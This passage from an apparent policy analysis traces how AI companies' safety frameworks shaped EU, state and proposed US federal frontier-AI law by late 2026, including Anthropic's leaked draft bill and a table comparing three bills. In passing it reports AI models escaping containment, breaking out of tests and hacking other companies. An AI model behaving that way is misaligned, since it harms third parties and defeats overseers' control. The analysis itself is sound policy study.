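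- By 4 December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws.

A year after the order, then, companies still had to comply with the state laws that it was supposed to restrain.

### What Europe promised

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act's timetable. Rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies that had prepared on time would have spent money earlier than they needed to, and the delay would have benefited their slower rivals.

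EU courts also protect legitimate expectations, but only when an authority has given precise and unconditional assurances. A company normally can't expect legislation to stay the same. The proposed delay would have helped frontier developers little anyway, because their separate duties had applied since August 2025.

The Commission made those developers a more specific promise when the Code of Practice opened for signature in 2025. It said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith during the first year even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine these developers began. The promise was easy to keep because it was modest and had an end date. A signatory that missed a commitment in December 2026 could no longer rely on the promise.

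The AI Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, though this does not guarantee a lower fine. A company can rely on this requirement more than on the Commission's announcement, because officials can't withdraw the requirement without new legislation.

Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies less afraid to report, but it wouldn't stop an American state from using the same facts in court, as California has done with OpenAI's disclosures.

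### How company practice became law

Company frameworks have influenced legislation more than individual decisions by regulators. The clearest example is the capability threshold, on which Anthropic based its 2023 policy. SB 53 requires large developers to include thresholds in their frameworks. New York's RAISE Act requires them to describe "in detail" how they will test for catastrophic abilities. The EU Code calls for risk tiers based on a model's measurable capabilities.

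A company's idea can remain in the law after the company drops it. Anthropic abandoned its promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance, but the Code, published a few months later in July 2025, contains a similar requirement. Signatories must define at least one tier that no existing model has reached and estimate when they might pass it.

The rules for repeated testing changed in a similar way. Anthropic's first RSP set a fixed interval for new tests. Under the Code, signatories choose their own "trigger points" for lighter evaluations, based for example on training compute, the stage of development or the number of users. A signatory could therefore test less often than Anthropic once promised to.

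American lawmakers were less willing to write the promise to stop into law. Most company frameworks named conditions for halting development, but SB 53 does not require them to. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, then dropped it in negotiations with the governor. The Code is stricter because signatories agree to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, though they judge that themselves.

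These similarities don't prove that legislators copied from companies. METR had designed such policies partly as practice for regulation, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* attributes the July 2025 amendments to SB 53 to recommendations from an expert group that the governor had convened. But a legislator who wanted to require published frameworks in 2025 could point to companies that already had them, which made it hard for the industry to call the idea unworkable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus emerging around safety frameworks even as US politics turned against AI regulation.

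### A floor or a ceiling

Amodei's argument for voluntary measures depends on published practice becoming a legal minimum. In his November 2026 essay, he presented Anthropic's recent steps as a first attempt to follow the legislation he was proposing. If one company shows that a precaution is affordable, the law can require it of every company, including those that would never have adopted it voluntarily.

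One risk is that lawmakers will require only what companies already do. California did roughly that in 2025, when it passed the narrower SB 53 after the governor had vetoed a broader bill. SB 53 added little burden for companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had safety frameworks.

In June 2026, OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal law, which called for government assessments before release and legal liability for severe harms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that much of the blueprint's force depended on unfinished details. The assessments would be only as good as the staff and tools of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. The blueprint relied on a new industry of private assessors, although the government might test the roughly five frontier labs faster and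 more independently itself. It also stated the principle of liability but did not set a workable standard for it.

Anthropic's draft bill is the best evidence for the ceiling worry. Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October, and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it with the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Both bills required outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft let the evaluators certify themselves. Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

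Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could have blocked a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, which would not have deferred to the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

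The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. It gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. It would have replaced Illinois's annual audits, due to start in 2028, with audits by firms that had vouched for themselves. A federal law like this would make a company's preferred standard the upper limit on what regulators could require.

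Hashim did credit the draft with good provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against it than that the government would be unable to enforce rules against everyone. That fear is understandable after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, but it is a poor basis for a law that also governs its competitors. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Six weeks later, Amodei proposed evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

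### The federal proposals of late 2026

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had outlined the SAFE AI Act in November and then released a discussion draft. The table compares the three bills with what leading companies had already volunteered.

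| | Leading companies' practice | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Company staff, plus outsiders on terms the company accepts | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who decides what is safe enough | The company | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator, by approving each advanced model before release | The government, by setting standards models must meet |
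| Does it cover models used only internally? | Sometimes | The July version allowed emergency orders against them | Approval applies to releases | Yes, with testing before internal use |
| Limits on the pace of development | Anthropic's 14-day wait, as an experiment | None | None | CAISI could limit how fast abilities grow, or the resources that go into them |

Most of the subjects these bills cover came from company practice. METR had staff at Anthropic before the SAFE AI draft proposed putting government evaluators inside companies. The draft goes further by taking decisions away from the company. Anthropic can end METR's access or require some redactions, whereas a developer could not remove a government evaluator. Anthropic can also abandon its 14-day wait, but under the draft CAISI could require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated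 research.

The draft would also take a large step on liability by making developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. After an attack like the one in July, for example, Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI had broken its own policy. OpenAI had endorsed liability in principle, but no company had published a framework accepting responsibility on those terms.

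The FRONTIER Act stays closer to the companies' approach. Its July version required the largest developers to publish frameworks, submit to outside audits and report serious incidents, according to Capitol Releases, which archives congressional press releases. Without binding safety standards, an auditor may have to judge a company mainly by the rules it wrote for itself. The main exception is the power to block a model, which a company can't remove by revising its framework.

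On this evidence, companies' published practice was close to an upper limit on regulation in 2025 and had become more of a minimum by late 2026. The companies' policies don't explain the change by themselves. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced the SAFE AI outline, quoted Jacobs complaining that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. She called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and wanted Americans' safety never to depend on "a company's promise". Beyer also cited recent incidents. Companies had shown which precautions were possible, but it apparently took several public failures for legislators to propose taking the final decision away from them.

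Strong provisions are easier to propose than to pass, and the earlier New York bill lost its toughest one before it reached the governor. Only the SAFE AI draft has a Republican backer, and it has just one. Its emergency power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Until then, the frontier labs would still operate largely under state law and policies they can rewrite themselves.
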